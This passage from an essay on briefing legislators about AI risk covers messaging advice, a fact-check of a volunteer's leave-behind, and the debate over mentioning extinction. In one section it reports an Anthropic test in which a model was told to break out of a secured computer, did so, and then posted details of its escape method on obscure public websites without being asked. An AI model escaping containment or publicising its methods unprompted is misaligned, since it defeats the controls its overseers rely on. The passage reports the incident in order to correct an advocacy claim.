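She tells advocates never to change their message to please a party, since people will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting them. In a later review of his own account, Wasil advises them to argue from American interests, because officials in Washington judge even a treaty by what it does for the United States. Both can be right if advocates vary their reasons but keep the same aim. An advocate can tell one office that uncontrolled AI threatens American security and another that it threatens everyone. But telling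 one office that the aim is to beat China and another that it is to halt development would change the message itself, and the two offices may talk to each other.

Practitioners also advise newcomers to wear a suit, accept a coffee if offered one, and check what is in their bags, since García Martínez once saw security guards delay a visitor over a can of chickpeas.

### After the meeting

The American Historical Association tells its members to hand over a single page as they leave a meeting with legislative staff. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) says someone new to the subject should be able to understand the page. The staffer may write a memo about the meeting days later, when nobody is there to explain what the visitor meant.

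After his best meetings, Wasil sent a personal follow-up. He judged success by whether offices then asked more questions, introduced him to colleagues or worked with him on proposals. García Martínez writes repeatedly to members who don't reply. She says that nobody has been angry with her, but that parliamentarians would be too polite to tell her.

An early meeting can also make it easier to send staff evidence later. The guide *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* encourages people to approach legislators as constituents and keep sending staff news about AI. Its writer had met with one office before the Hugging Face break-in, and so was well placed to send it reliable coverage when the news came out. The guide doesn't show what the staff did with the material.

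### A leave-behind, checked

A volunteer's documents from April 2026 show how hard the advice is to follow. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* describes them as material for meetings with congressional offices. They are a four-page leave-behind, *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), and a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the visitor's own use. The leave-behind is four times the recommended length, but it prints sources beside the incidents of AI misbehaviour it describes, one for each, so a staffer can check them. The table covers some of the claims in both documents.

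| Claim | What supports it | Could a staffer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extinction statement, quoted in full with some of its signatories | The published statement | Yes, as the opinion of those who signed |
| Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent (leave-behind, page 1) | One named person's estimate | Yes, with his name |
| "The CEOs building these systems" give that estimate (leave-behind, page 4) | The same person's estimate | No |
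| Experts disagree about the size of the risk, but "even the floor is 10%" (cheat sheet) | No source | No |
| "64% support" for using national security agencies to prohibit superintelligence (cheat sheet) | A poll in which 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe | Only with the poll's own question |
| The "rate of AI improvement" is doubling about every four months (leave-behind) | Figures for the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time | Only as a claim about those tasks |
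| National security agencies already have the authority to act (leave-behind) | No statute named | Not until a lawyer finds the statute |
| The lessons come from "140+ congressional briefings" (cheat sheet) | ControlAI's 140 briefings of UK lawmakers | No |

The documents attribute the estimate of 10 to 25 percent first to Dario Amodei and then to chief executives in general. The cheat sheet presents 10 percent as the lowest figure that any expert would give, and uses it to compare AI to an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing. Several experts are counterexamples to the claim about a minimum, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such estimates are meaningless, and Phil Blunsom of Cohere, who told the Lords committee that he saw no strong existential risk from language models.

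The poll has a similar problem. People who want developers to wait for proof of safety may not want the Defense Department to enforce the wait, and the leave-behind doesn't cite any polling on that question.

The word "congressional" is a less important mistake, but an easy one to catch. An aide who asked which congressional offices took part would learn that the briefings were in Britain. The cheat sheet also gives the share of lawmakers who took a public stance as one in three. That rate comes from the first 70 or so meetings, and the later rate was higher, so here the volunteer undersold the campaign. Some of these errors seem to be due to haste.

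The leave-behind's recent milestones include the unsourced claim that AI has crossed the threshold for helping people without specialised training make known biological weapons. The same page quotes Amodei from January 2026, when he thought models were approaching the point where, "without safeguards", they could help someone with a science degree. A model may have crossed the threshold by April, but the best laboratory trial, which used models from 2025, had found no clear improvement in what beginners could do.

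The most instructive claim is about a model that escaped a secured computer, because the leave-behind names its source and still misdescribes it. The incident appears under a heading about things AI systems did "without being instructed". The source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the safety and abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message a researcher. Only what it did next was its own idea. It posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites. A version that a staffer could defend would be:

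> In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, a simulated user told an AI model to break out of a secured computer and contact a researcher. The model did both. It then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

This is longer, but no critic can dismiss it by pointing out that the model was following orders. The claim about probability needs only a name and a counterweight:

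> Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. Some other experts think nobody can give a meaningful figure.

A careful briefer would add the date of Amodei's estimate, which the leave-behind omits, and would also date any documents, since they can be revised. Anthropic corrected its report the day after publishing it, partly because the report had attributed a quotation to the wrong model.

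### Whether to begin with extinction

Some advisers think visitors should begin with harms people already recognise. The best evidence for this is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger regulation of AI and are looking for messages that will move the public to demand it. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction did worst of the six themes overall, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

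Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the lowest-ranked theme did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test only ranked messages against one another, so that theme may still have moved some people. The winning theme also had a weakness, because focus group participants who worried about jobs tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom as a reason for political action.

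The main limitation is that the respondents were members of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, but García Martínez has used that statement to hold legislators' attention for 45 minutes. Staff answer to voters and also care who signs a statement, so neither example is enough to establish what works on them.

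The case for speaking plainly rests mostly on experience. García Martínez tells advocates who believe humanity faces extinction that hiding that belief does nobody a favour, and the signatures on ControlAI's statement are the best evidence that plain speaking can succeed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He recalls a dinner at which the guests, urged to speak their minds, told an elected official only that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a far greater worry.

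Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky then wrote a bluntly titled book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By Soares's count, they asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly. Retired general Jack Shanahan gave a qualified endorsement. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction but still wanted precautions, so an official can accept a request without accepting the forecast behind it.

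Soares admits that this evidence is filtered, since most elected officials declined to comment and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Soares seems to describe the same dinner again in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence.

Soares and a friend also draw opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Newsom vetoed. The friend, who helped draft it, thought that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought that the bill's mildness had misled politicians into seeing it as an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

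In the piece on avoiding extinction, Soares gives four reasons not to disguise concern about extinction as concern about other harms. People notice dishonesty, the disguise is unnecessary, rules on deepfakes won't stop superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead listeners gradually from other harms to extinction. He and Yudkowsky do not claim to be experts in politics.

Others recommend a middle course. *How to discuss AI Risks*, from the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, advises starting with the ordinary wish for technology that works as intended before mentioning existential risk. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve goals officials already have, such as using AI to speed up vaccine development. It stresses that the second benefit must be genuine. A reader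 of García Martínez's article who used to work in policy thought that getting a politician to raise AI at all could count as a success, even if the terms were milder than campaigners would like.

Part of the dispute is about which topic to raise first, and a visitor can follow the message test on that point without hiding anything. They can open with something the staffer can check, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and still state the larger fear, and how uncertain it is, before leaving. The rest of the dispute is about where laws on familiar harms lead. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public anger about jobs and children to create demand for broader safeguards, while Soares expects Congress to deal with those harms and stop there. The chatbot bills are evidence for his view, because age checks and parental controls would do nothing about superintelligence. But one mother's request for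 independent testing before release was close to what the Center for AI Policy wanted, which supports Trippenbach and colleagues.

Wasil thought the AI policy community in Washington discouraged both newcomers and directness. He wanted experienced people to offer tips and explain exactly what could go wrong, but found them too protective of their own efforts. He didn't name these people, who disagreed with him, and his account doesn't include their side. He accepted that some of their fears were reasonable, because he had met people who wanted to work on AI policy without understanding the basic arguments about safety.

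### When to hold back

Wasil suggests that would-be briefers ask themselves some questions:

- What will they say when the staffer asks what they came to discuss?
- Are they curious about how other people see the world?
- Will they sound alarmist?
- Do they know the facts about AI, and will they recognise when they have reached the limit of what they know?

Anyone unhappy with the answers should practise before approaching an office that matters. Newcomers need not be put off by a lack of political background, since Wasil had little himself, or by having a technical one. García Martínez has sometimes heard researchers say they are unsuited to talking to lawmakers, but says that colleagues at ControlAI with scientific backgrounds do it very well.

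Oliver and Cairney note that academics who engage with policymakers can lose the respect of their peers, and that this risk most affects junior researchers without permanent posts. Women and people of colour may also face more personal abuse. David Nutt, a British scientist, lost his post as a government adviser after publicly criticising drug policy.

A newcomer should first consult someone who has briefed the same legislature. Someone working on the same bill is ideal because they will know of negotiations that a badly timed visit could upset. PauseAI and Torchbearer Community offer coaching to volunteers, according to a comment on García Martínez's article. Coaches from campaign groups usually share the volunteer's beliefs, so an outsider who doubts those beliefs should also read the document the volunteer plans to leave with staff. That reader would probably have questioned the claim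 that "even the floor is 10%".

A poor briefing can put a false figure into a member's speech or use up the one meeting an office was willing to give the subject. It can also hurt the next visitor, because an office may not distinguish carefully between one advocate and another. The senior House Democrat who dismissed Coxon was already wary of people with extreme predictions. Wasil also warns against too much caution, because advocates who hold back can miss good opportunities.

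The preparation a visitor needs depends on what they plan to present. A constituent who only wants to say that AI worries them needs very little, and will get a meeting more easily than other visitors. Anyone citing a probability needs to know where it came from, and anyone proposing a clause for a bill needs a lawyer to help with the wording.

### How little of this anyone has tested

Oliver and Cairney reviewed 86 publications that advise academics on dealing with policymakers. Most were blogs, letters and editorials, and few were based on any evaluation. Much of the advice came from people who considered themselves successful, so readers seldom hear from those who did the same things and failed. The advice was inconsistent, for example on whether to make simple, definitive statements or convey complexity. Many of the publications cited each other, sometimes repeating the same wording.

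Advice on AI risk spreads in the same way. The cheat sheet copies its lessons from García Martínez, who recommends Wasil's account to readers in the United States. Wasil called her work fantastic in a comment on her article. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent accounts would be.

American University's *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers* draws more directly on the people being briefed. Its research team interviewed 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, surveyed more than 600 scientists, and asked which practices work best and worst. The answers are still opinions, and they concern science in general. Booth and Wagstaff, who worked in the Senate, recommend concrete proposals and one-page briefs, as the advocates do, but they don't say when to mention extinction.

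Biosecurity specialists appear to have published no comparable guide for newcomers, but some have set good examples. Casagrande told senators what his tests had not shown, and Pannu opened her testimony with what she wanted Congress to do.

A campaign that already holds many meetings could test the main dispute by choosing at random whether to open each briefing with the extinction statement or a documented incident. It would present either one truthfully and record whether the office asked a follow-up question within a month. With 140 briefings split evenly between the two openings, the campaign could reliably detect only a large difference, such as follow-up questions from 33 percent of offices after one and 56 percent after the other.
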